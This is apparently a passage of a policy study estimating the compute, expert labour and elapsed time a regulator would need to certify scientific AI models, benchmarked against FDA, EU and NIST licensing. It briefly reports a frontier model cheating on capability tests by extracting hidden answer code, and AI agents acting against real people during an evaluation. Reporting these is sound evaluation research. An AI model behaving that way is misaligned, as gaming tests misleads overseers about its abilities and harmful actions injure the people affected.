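An agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. In one customer-service test that the EvalEval Coalition cites, an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running a test eight times takes eight times as much compute. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000 with one run of each combination, and would cost about $320,000 with eight. Testing on The Well would take 7,680 H100-hours instead of 960, or about 2,300 if the evaluator searched for the best learning rate once and repeated only the runs that used it.

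Even eight repeats may be too few for certification, because the regulator wants to show that a model cannot do something. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all *n* attempts is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If an evaluator allows eight attempts at a task, a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all of them 43% of the time, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. Getting that risk below 5% takes 29 attempts. A large set of related tasks gives a model with the ability more chances to show it, but the tasks cost money.

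Many models that only make predictions always return the same output for the same input, so evaluators need to run each fixed test only once. Results vary when evaluators train the model further, because training depends on random starting values and the order of the data. Repeating that training multiplies the compute needed for elicitation but doesn't change the compute needed for the fixed tests.

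### Do larger test budgets matter for models that are not agents?

An evaluator also has to decide how long a model may work on each task. For language models, this limit is usually a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write. Work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggests that many evaluators set the budget too low.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They let the models submit several answers and ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five times without. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget, or over the top of the range where published budgets vary.

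| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

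The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, was tiny, and multiplying it by more than 600 barely changed the score.

In cybersecurity, a larger token budget can greatly increase a model's measured capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimated the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours with a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A regulator that used the smaller budget would have badly underestimated the model.

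The larger budget is affordable for a single attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, 2026) reports that an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats. AISI's main cyber set has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each would cost about $3,550 at the average price, equivalent to 1,400 H100-hours.

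It is much less clear that any of this applies to scientific models that are not agents. AISI found the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written, and left open how far the finding extends to other fields. A conventional neural network for weather forecasting performs a fixed number of calculations for each forecast, so it has no token budget to raise, and extra time would not change the answer.

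Models that generate designs are harder to test because the result could depend heavily on how many candidates the evaluator draws. The best of ten thousand molecules from a generator will probably be better than the best of ten. McFadyen and colleagues saw something similar on HealthBench, where long attempts had achieved little. When they split the same budget into ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. A regulator would therefore need a rule for how many candidates to draw.

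For models that only predict, the effort put into adapting them probably matters more than the time they get during the test. When Širca and colleagues trained only the final layers of the EEG models, average accuracy across the datasets ranged from 43% to 63%, worse than the small conventional network. Training the whole network raised the best model to 71%. They traced much of the shortfall to how the final layers combined the model's internal signals, and a different method improved every model they tried it on. An evaluator who trained only the final layers could have wrongly concluded that these models had learned little.

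### Testing compared with training

Based on Scher and colleagues' figures, a training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,800 H100-hours. The following comparison between a single 960-hour test and training assumes that training time grows in proportion to FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Training time (H100-hours) | A 960-hour test as a share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 28 | 34 times |
| 10^22 | 2,800 | 34% |
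| 10^23 | 28,000 | 3.4% |
| 10^24 | 280,000 | 0.3% |

For the largest scientific models, even a compute-heavy test would add little to the compute used in training. It would add about 0.6% for xTrimoPGLM-100B and 0.15% for Evo 2. For DNABERT, which took about 30 H100-hours to train, the same test would take 32 times as much compute as training did. The ratio is even higher for the networks in The Well, because an evaluator needs 80 training runs to test a design that takes one run to train.

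The draft agreement requires approval only for models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, so a single 960-hour test would use at most about a third as much compute as training. Most published models used far less than 10^22 FLOP. If a regulator wanted a certificate for every one, testing them all this thoroughly would take more compute than their developers used to build them.

The training times are probably too short, because they rest on assumptions about chip speed that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. A laboratory that used 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic at the same efficiency would need about twice as long, and the ratio at 10^22 FLOP would fall from a third to a sixth.

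The regulator's own tests might also fall under the treaty, because many of them involve training. Eight repeats of a test like The Well would use up to about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If the Technical Body counted them as one run, the evaluators would need approval from the American and Chinese inspectors before they could test the model. Negotiators could easily avoid this by exempting safety evaluations, which are already on the draft's list of possible exemptions.

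### Low, middle and high estimates

These costs support three estimates for one certificate. Each combines a search for abilities outside the model's field with elicitation of hazards inside it.

| Estimate | Search for general abilities | Elicitation of hazards | Total H100-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 (cheapest EEG foundation model) | 4 (five repeats of 0.72) | 15 | $40 |
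| Middle | 60 (median EEG foundation model) | 145 (five repeats of 28.9) | 200 | $500 |
| High | 7,680 (eight repeats of The Well) | 230 (eight repeats of 28.9) | 8,000 | $20,000 |

For a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, the low estimate for testing is 0.5% of training compute, the middle estimate is 7%, and the high estimate is nearly three times training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, even the high estimate is about 3%. All three estimates exclude wages and use April 2026 prices.

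The low figure suits a small model that makes one kind of prediction and has no obvious dangerous use. The middle figure is a reasonable default for a biological or chemical foundation model. Its main weakness is that the EEG models have at most 69 million parameters, while a model near the Monitored Threshold may have billions. Testing a large model could therefore take several times as much compute.

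The high figure of 8,000 H100-hours applies if the regulator insists on training from scratch. Testing a scientific assistant built on a large language model would take about as much compute, for different reasons. Broad language tests on the scale of HELM could take 4,200 H100-hours, AISI's cyber tasks 1,400 and five passes through RE-Bench up to 1,700, for a total of 7,300. Running all nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with eight repeats would cost about $36,000 per model, equivalent to 14,000 H100-hours, so 8,000 is not an upper limit for such models.

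None of the estimates includes rerunning the declared training. A complete rerun would take as much compute as the original training, from 2,800 H100-hours at the Monitored Threshold to 280,000 at the Strict Threshold. Rerunning a randomly chosen 1% would take between 28 and 2,800 H100-hours. For the largest models, that partial rerun would take 14 times the middle estimate for all the other tests.

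## How much expert labour and calendar time does one certificate take?

The middle estimate for compute, about $500 per certificate, would pay for less than a day of an experienced evaluator's time, so labour will probably cost a regulator far more than compute. Labour is also harder to estimate, because testing organisations rarely publish how many hours they spend on a model. This section measures it in person-weeks; a full-time employee works about 45 a year.

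### The work on one application

A reviewer begins by reading the application. For a small weather model, a competent engineer could probably do this in a day. An application that has to argue its case takes longer. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's written argument about the risk of its models automating AI research. It concluded that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. A reviewer needs to know the field well to spot faults like these.

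The reviewer then checks the training data and code. Nobody can read the 9.3 trillion base pairs used to train Evo 2, so the reviewer would inspect a sample, search for sequences that should be absent, and confirm that the code loads only the declared files. This might take two days for a model trained on one public weather archive, or several weeks for a chemistry model trained on text from thousands of sources.

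Next, an evaluator chooses tests for the model's field and adapts them to its inputs and outputs. If the field has no tests, someone has to build them, which is a much larger job.

Elicitation takes skill, and the time required varies widely. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that specialists at AISI, the British testing institute, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Most scientific models never refuse a request, so their evaluators would spend the time finding good training settings instead.

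Interpreting test results can be harder than getting them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust and relied partly on other benchmarks and the general trend. A scientific assistant built on a language model could cheat in the same way, though a weather model could not.

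Finally, someone has to write the decision and defend it. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A regulator with legal powers would not need a developer's permission to publish, but it would still have to protect trade secrets and justify its refusals to applicants and, under the draft agreement, to two governments.

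### One evaluation at METR

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff measure one model's time horizon. They first connect the model to a scaffold and learn how the model behaves. For an unreleased model, they also set up access controls and fix problems with the developer's interface. For an open model, they have to find a company that runs it correctly and does not store METR's private tasks. They then choose the best scaffold by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks.

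The main test uses a separate, larger set of tasks. METR runs the model six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. This should take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart the runs. Staff then look for signs of cheating using language models, keyword searches and manual review, and several people check the suspicious runs and decide the scores. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

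METR's account does not give the team size. If three people worked full time, they would spend three to six person-weeks on only one kind of test, using an existing suite.

METR skips some models because its capacity is limited. It prioritises measurements that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI, and in August 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not measured. A regulator could not skip applicants, because each one needs a decision before training. METR says in a job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, that its evaluations do not yet have the scale, reliability and speed for a formal role in regulation.

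### The one-off cost of a test suite

Much of the work goes into building the test suite, before any model is tested. For chemistry and biology, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Specialists, mostly with PhDs, answered them to provide a human baseline. AISI also scored AI-written laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale, then had some of them carried out in a real laboratory to check the scores. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt its tasks.

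Suites can also go out of date quickly. METR expanded its software suite in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could solve almost everything in it. In November, METR published results from harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which lists eleven contributors. If they each spent half their time on it for nine months, the total would be about 190 person-weeks, including some spent running the models.

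AI cannot yet take over designing the tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A suite for one scientific field should be easier to build than METR's and last longer, since protein models are not improving at every kind of task at once. A reasonable guess is 100 person-weeks, with a range of 50 to 200. The regulator can spread this over all the models it tests before the suite needs replacing:

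labour per certificate = recurring labour + (labour to build the suite ÷ models tested with it)

Biology has an estimated 30 models a year above the Monitored Threshold. If a suite lasted two years, it would add less than two person-weeks to each model's total. In a field with only three such models a year, the same suite would add about 17 person-weeks per model, which could easily exceed the recurring work. Fields with few such models would therefore need the most labour per certificate, even if their models were harmless.

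### What existing testers manage

Published staff numbers and model counts give a rough upper limit on labour per model. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to UPI (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which suggests that CAISI has about 30 people.

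METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Its public list includes about 18 models measured in the year to May 2026. Most of its funding comes from donations. It takes no money from AI companies, but they let it use their models for free.

| Tester | Staff | Yearly budget | Models or evaluations a year | Person-weeks for each, if staff did nothing else |
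|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 100 | £66 million (about $88 million) | 15 | 300 |
| CAISI | About 30 | $15 million | 16 | 85 |
| METR | 35 | No figure found | 18 | 90 |

CAISI's rate assumes that it spread its 40 evaluations over the two and a half years since the US government announced the office, under an earlier name, in late 2023. Several of those evaluations may be of the same model. AISI's figure is probably too high because it divides the institute's current staff by its output in its early years, when it had fewer people.

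AISI, CAISI and METR all do much besides testing. AISI studies how to align and control AI systems, advises ministers, awards research grants and publishes software for other testers. CAISI manages voluntary agreements with developers and tests foreign models. IFP, an American think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for CAISI's duties. Between March and June 2026, METR assessed the risks from internal models at four companies, reviewed companies' own risk assessments, released software for running evaluations and surveyed the automation of AI research (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

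If a fifth of staff time went into testing, which is a guess, the labour per model would be 60 person-weeks at AISI, 17 at CAISI and 18 at METR. These figures are for frontier language models, which need tests in many fields. AISI's closest work to certifying scientific models came later, in October 2026, when it published one study of whether removing dangerous data from the training of open protein models keeps them safe, and another of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools.

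### Which delays would more staff remove?

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Testers often have to share one connection to the model and reach its usage limit before they can finish thorough tests. Tests are also becoming more expensive. The testing company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

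More staff would do little to fix short deadlines or limited access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that both problems arise because developers cooperate voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them. AISI is in the same position. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to demand a model. Under the draft agreement, the Technical Body could demand the model, and any delay would hurt the developer instead.

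Some steps have to happen in order, however large the team is. An evaluator must finish elicitation before the main test and find good training settings before repeating a run with them. A test like The Well would take 40 days on one H100. On 80 chips it would take 12 hours, plus another 12 for any repeats, so this time would depend on the number of chips rather than the number of people. Laboratory checks take as long as the experiment itself.

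Accidents can stop work. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after reporting in August 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people during an evaluation. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation activity only around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. A larger team of testers would have had to wait for the same changes.

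Hiring helps most with work that people can divide, such as reading files, adapting tests and checking suspicious runs. It also shortens the queue, because a larger staff can handle several applications at once.

### Two inspectors for every run

Under the draft agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve each monitored run on site. The middle scenario for demand is 120 approvals a year, with a range of 45 to 300. The number of inspectors needed also depends on how long they stay, which the draft does not specify.

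Suppose an approval visit takes a week, including travel, and an average run lasts four weeks, about as long as 16 H100s would need for 4 × 10^22 FLOP. About nine runs would be in progress at any time. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each.

| What inspectors do | Person-weeks per run, for each country | Inspectors needed, for each country | Range |
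|---|---|---|---|
| Visit before the run | 1 | 3 | 1 to 7 |
| Visit, then attend the run in working hours | 5 | 14 | 5 to 34 |
| Visit, then attend the run day and night | 18 | 48 | 18 to 119 |

Even the largest of these numbers is small for two governments that believe superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scheduling may be a bigger problem. If each country could supply an inspector in 80% of weeks, and their absences were unrelated, both inspectors would be available in only 64% of weeks. Chinese and American inspectors would also need visas for each other's countries and permission to enter the facilities there.

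The inspectors would have to be well qualified, because they must judge whether the code uses only approved methods. The nearest existing arrangement is at Anthropic, which announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026). That is about a sixth of METR's staff for a single company, although their task is much broader than approving one training run.

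### People who know both fields

Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to staff the independent audits that American lawmakers are now proposing, and that training more could take longer than many expect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also lists rapid growth in the number of auditors among the conditions for a working system. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, says METR can raise the money to grow but cannot find the people, even though it offers salaries of up to $503,000. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000).

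Those shortages are of people who can test general AI models. Certifying a scientific model also takes knowledge of the science. The evaluator of a genome model has to know how to fine-tune it and which of its predictions would help someone make a pathogen. A regulator could pair a machine-learning engineer with a virologist, but they would have to explain a good deal to each other, which would add hours to the work.

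Biology probably has the best supply of experts. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, employs specialists in virology and machine learning and builds tests for biological AI models. Its AI team tripled in size during 2025 (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*). But the team also works for frontier developers and CAISI and contributes to an EU contract, so a new regulator would compete for its time. Materials science and weather forecasting seem to have no equivalent organisation, but their models are mostly less dangerous, so a part-time scientific adviser might be enough.

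Requiring evaluators to be independent further reduces the supply of them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake when he joined AISI. In a small scientific field, the people who best understand a new model are likely to be its developers' collaborators or competitors.

A moratorium on frontier training might ease the shortage of machine-learning engineers, since many would need other work and some could become evaluators, but it would not increase the supply of virologists.

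### Estimates for one certificate

No organisation seems to have published a breakdown of labour by task. The figures below are estimates, based loosely on METR's account of its own work and the staff time per model at the three testers.

| Task | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the application | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Check training data and code | 0.3 | 2 | 6 |
| Choose and adapt tests | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
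| Run elicitation and tests | 0.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Interpret the results | 0.2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Write and defend the decision | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| American and Chinese inspectors together | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total person-weeks (estimate)** | **2** | **11** | **40** |
| **Elapsed weeks (estimate)** | **2** | **8** | **26** |

The low estimate is for a weather model with public data and a ready-made test, and it assumes that each inspector needs little more than a day. The middle estimate is for a protein or chemistry model in a field that already has a test suite. Without the inspectors, it is 9 person-weeks, about half the figure for METR or CAISI, because a scientific model needs tests in fewer fields than a frontier language model. The high estimate is for a scientific assistant built on a language model, or a genome model with possible military uses, and it assumes that inspectors attend the whole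 run during working hours.

Elapsed time includes the review before training and the tests afterwards, but not the training itself or any time in a queue. For a team of three, excluding the inspectors' work:

elapsed weeks = waiting for people and documents + machine and laboratory time + (person-weeks ÷ 3)

| Estimate | Waiting | Machine and laboratory time | Labour, shared by three people | Elapsed weeks |
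|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Middle | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| High | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

In the middle case, doubling the team would shorten the process from 8 weeks to 6.5, and adding more people could not bring it below 5. The waiting times are the least reliable part of the estimate because they depend on how quickly applicants answer questions and how readily two rival governments agree.

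The labour in the middle estimate would cost about $48,000 in salaries alone at the top of AISI's normal pay range, and $123,000 at the top of METR's. Building a test suite would cost extra.

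## How fast do existing licensing systems work?

The estimates so far are that a typical certificate takes 11 person-weeks of labour and eight weeks of elapsed time, not counting any queue. No regulator has tried to certify AI models at that pace, but the estimates can be checked against other regulators' records.

Three systems are useful here because they decide on individual applications, whereas nuclear and chemical inspectors mostly check sites. The FDA clears medical devices for sale in the United States. In the EU, organisations called notified bodies certify devices under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly validate cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data in products the two governments buy.

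| System | Applications a year | Decisions a year | Reviewers | Cost per application | Typical time | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device clearance | 3,966 | 3,377 | 1,200, for all device applications | $11,000 in reviewers' pay | 5 months | 1,551, of which 45 are late |
| EU notified bodies | At least 4,400 | 5,800 certificates | 4,900, including those for diagnostic tests | No official figure | 13 to 18 months | Roughly 14,000 |
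| Cryptographic modules | No official figure | 200 to 400 (estimate) | No figure found | $200,000 or more, paid by the applicant | 11 months | About 200 |

The FDA's applications are from the year to September 2025, and the EU's are from the year to February 2026. The FDA's cost figure covers only the regulator's own labour, while the figure for cryptographic modules includes laboratories and consultants.

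All of these systems take much longer than eight weeks. FDA clearance takes 20 weeks on average, validation of a cryptographic module takes 50, and an EU certificate usually takes 56 to 78.

### Device clearance at the FDA

The FDA's most used route is the 510(k), which requires the applicant to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* counts 4,151 of these applications. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives details for the 3,966 that its device centre reviews itself. By the end of June 2026, the centre had decided 3,377 of them and cleared 96% of those. Applicants had withdrawn or abandoned another 386.

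The user-fee report does not separate AI-enabled devices from others. The FDA authorised 258 AI-enabled devices in 2025, equivalent to about 8% of these decisions.

A decision took 141 days on average. The application was with the FDA for just under 76 of those days and with the applicant for just under 66. The FDA has promised to decide 95% of applications within 90 days, not counting time the applicant spends answering questions. It met that deadline 98% of the time, though about 40% of decisions came between day 85 and day 90. An average review takes 104 hours of work, so an application spends most of its time at the FDA waiting for someone to work on it.

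The 1,551 pending applications are not really a backlog. In a system that keeps up with demand, the number in progress should be:

applications per day × average days per application

For the FDA this is 10.9 × 141, or about 1,530, which is almost exactly the number pending.

User fees from companies help the FDA keep up, and covered $420 million of the device programme's $683 million cost in the 2025 fiscal year. In return, the FDA commits to deadlines, and its fee income can rise if it meets certain targets. One such increase raised its 2025 hiring goal from 24 people to 83, and it hired 79 despite a federal hiring freeze.

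Deadlines like these speed up the regulator but not the applicant. The FDA and industry also share a target for total time, which was 124 days for applications from the 2024 fiscal year, but the actual average was 139 days. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that clearances in the first half of 2026 took about 156 days on average.

Comparison with an existing device also saves a great deal of work. The FDA's staff record their hours, so the saving is visible.

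| Type of application | Average review hours | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change to an approved high-risk device | 28 | 0.7 |
| Device similar to an existing one (510(k)) | 104 | 2.6 |
| Significant change to an approved high-risk device | 174 | 4.4 |
| New type of device with no similar predecessor (De Novo) | 717 | 18 |
| High-risk device (premarket approval) | 2,077 | 52 |

High-risk devices take longest partly because they need more evidence. It is fairer to compare the 510(k) route, for devices with a similar predecessor, with the De Novo route, for devices without one. Lacking a predecessor makes the work seven times greater.

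The FDA can also approve planned changes in advance. A manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them, and updates that follow the approved plan need no new application. This suits AI software that developers retrain regularly, but the FDA's performance data do not show how many applications these plans have avoided.

Reviewing takes up a small share of the programme's labour. The five kinds of application in the table take about 710,000 hours a year to review, equivalent to 400 full-time staff, while the programme employs about 2,050 people. It also needs managers, lawyers, factory inspectors and IT staff, and its reviewers spend time on other work, such as answering about 4,500 requests a year for advice before an application.

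So a fifth of the labour goes directly into reviews, the same share as the earlier guess for AI testers. At average pay, the 104 hours cost about $11,000. Adding a share of all other costs would bring a 510(k) to about $100,000. A regulator of AI models that budgeted only for its reviewers' hours could likewise underestimate its costs by a factor of nine.

### Notified bodies in the EU

Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments authorise to assess medical devices. By the end of February 2026, manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications with them under the Medical Device Regulation and received 18,010 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey of all 52 bodies. A year earlier, the totals were 28,489 and 12,177. Some bodies changed how they count between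 the two dates, which lowered the later application total, so manufacturers probably filed more than 4,400 new applications over the year.

Excluding 989 refusals, applications outnumber certificates by about 14,000, which is more than two years' work at the current rate. The figure is rough because some manufacturers have withdrawn and one application can produce several certificates.

The backlog began because manufacturers had to replace their old certificates under stricter rules, and few bodies could issue the new ones. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the notified bodies' association Team-NB, counts 18 authorised bodies in 2020. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* reports that the bodies were under pressure to do more assessments than they had the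 resources for.

In 2023 the EU extended the transition period so that most older devices could stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk, instead of May 2024. More certification bodies also joined, although new bodies take time to issue many certificates. Of the 41 bodies in Team-NB's survey, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, while the median body had issued 68.

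The shortage of assessors now seems mostly over. In the previous round of its survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of the 52 bodies were taking new clients. Applicants cause much of the remaining delay. Only 14 bodies say more than half the files they receive are complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025) reports that manufacturers account for 58% of the time an application takes.

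The extension lets manufacturers put off the work. Forty-eight bodies say that clients ask to submit their technical files late, and 22 say that fewer than a quarter of their clients have finished moving to the new rules. Many of the remaining applications could therefore arrive together shortly before the new deadlines.

The notified bodies' labour is harder to compare with the FDA's. They employ the equivalent of 4,900 full-time assessors, who issued about 6,700 certificates in a year, including those for diagnostic tests. That would be 33 person-weeks per certificate if the assessors did nothing else, but they also audit factories and monitor existing certificates. Costs are even less clear, since only 16 of the 53 bodies surveyed have a system that can report them.

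The queue understates the burden of licensing because some companies stop applying. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026) cites a study for the European Commission in which more than half of device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules. University laboratories, which produce most biological AI models and have less money for paperwork, might stop applying sooner.

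### Cryptographic modules

A manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory to test the module against a government standard. The validation programme's staff review the laboratory's report but do no testing themselves.

NIST's last 30 validations of cryptographic modules took 348 days on average, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). In the same article, NIST officials said the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, a website that copies NIST's public list every day, showed 198 modules on 10 September 2026. If each module stays on the list for six months to 348 days, the programme completes about 200 to 400 a year. The true number may be higher, because manufacturers can choose not to appear on the list.

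The main cause of the backlog was manual review. Staff, often junior, had to read hundreds of pages of technical documents for each module, many in files that software could not search. A change of standard also increased demand, because NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date after which government agencies could use modules validated under the old standard only in existing systems. Manufacturers therefore needed new certificates to keep selling to those agencies. Staff cuts made the backlog worse. The NIST laboratory that runs the programme lost about 89 people in a year and has 289 left, though these numbers cover all its work, not only validation.

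In June 2024 the programme introduced interim validation for modules that had waited a long time. It reviewed them less rigorously and issued certificates valid for two years instead of the usual five. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, says these certificates offer less assurance. By the programme's 2025 conference, staff had issued more than 147 of them, according to atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025). That equals four to nine months of normal output, so interim validation must have shortened the queue considerably.

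Some of that work was only postponed, because a manufacturer that wants a full certificate still needs a full review. The earliest interim certificates expired in mid-2026. NIST is now trying to automate parts of the process, which would be a more lasting solution.

The only cost estimate comes from *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, by the market analyst ABI Research. It puts the total for NIST's fees, the laboratory and consultants at $200,000 or more, and the time at 18 to 30 months. The time estimate is probably out of date, because the report also gives a queue of nearly two years, far longer than NIST's own figure.

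### Why narrowness is harder to certify

The regulators in all three systems mostly review evidence that others have produced. The FDA's 104 hours do not include the applicant's laboratory tests or clinical studies. The middle estimate for an AI certificate includes 5 person-weeks for comparable work, which consists of reading the application, checking the data and code, interpreting results and writing the decision. This is about twice as much time as a 510(k) takes and less than a third as much as a De Novo review, so the estimate looks reasonable for a moderately unfamiliar product. The other 6 person-weeks, for running tests and sending inspectors, have no direct equivalent in the FDA's figures.

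A regulator could save much of that labour by having developers run the tests, but developers benefit from testing carelessly, because the less effort they put into eliciting a model's general abilities, the narrower it looks. A manufacturer that wants to show that a device works has good reason to test it well, since a small or careless trial will probably fail to show a benefit. Device makers are similarly tempted to test carelessly for side effects, but for a certificate of narrowness the problem affects the whole application.

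Validating a cryptographic module is closer to certifying a model as narrow, since a good module should have no weaknesses. But laboratories check modules against a fixed list of requirements. No one has a list of every ability that a protein or chemistry model should lack, and a model that passed such a list could still have abilities that the list's writers overlooked. Paying independent laboratories to run the tests would still reduce the developer's influence over them, but few academic groups could afford it if the price came near $200,000.

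Clearance by similarity would also be of little use at first, because a new regulator would have no certified models to compare against. Its early reviews would be more like De Novo reviews than 510(k) reviews. Even later, a similar design would be weaker evidence than it is for most devices, because two models with the same architecture can have very different abilities if their developers trained them on different data.

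The EU's experience with medical devices is probably the best guide to the first few years of certification. If a moratorium required certificates for existing models as well as new ones, the regulator would receive thousands of applications while it was still hiring and before applicants knew what a complete application required. Extending the deadline would keep useful models available, as it did for medical devices, but it would also keep any dangerous ones in use.

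## Could case-by-case testing keep up?

If a regulator examined every model separately, its staffing would depend on the number of certificates and the labour each one takes. With a working year of 45 weeks:

staff = certificates a year × person-weeks per certificate ÷ 45

In the middle case, 120 certificates a year at 11 person-weeks each would need 29 people.

A full-time post in FDA device review costs about $333,000 a year, including salary, rent and shared services such as IT, based on figures in the agency's *FY 2025 MDUFA Financial Report*. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), which models the cost of nuclear licensing in the United States, uses $250 an hour, or $450,000 for a year of 1,800 hours. At that rate, the labour costs below would be about a third higher.

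annual cost = (staff × $333,000) + (certificates × compute cost per certificate)

The number of applications under review at any time, or open files, comes from the elapsed time per certificate:

open files = certificates a year × elapsed weeks ÷ 52

If 120 certificates were issued a year and each took eight weeks, about 18 files would be open at once. The table applies these formulas to the three levels of demand and to the low, middle and high estimates for one certificate.

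| Models that need a certificate | Estimate per certificate | Staff on casework | Annual cost | Open files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest runs (3 a year) | Low | 0.1 | $0.04 million | 0.1 |
| | Middle | 0.7 | $0.25 million | 0.5 |
| | High | 2.7 | $0.95 million | 1.5 |
| All monitored runs (120 a year) | Low | 5 | $1.8 million | 5 |
| | Middle | 29 | $9.8 million | 18 |
| | High | 107 | $38 million | 60 |
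| All published models (2,550 a year) | Low | 113 | $38 million | 98 |
| | Middle | 623 | $209 million | 392 |
| | High | 2,267 | $807 million | 1,275 |

Compute hardly affects these totals. In the middle case for monitored runs, compute costs $60,000 a year, less than 1% of the total. Even testing all published models would take only 510,000 H100-hours a year in the middle estimate, which 58 chips running continuously could supply.

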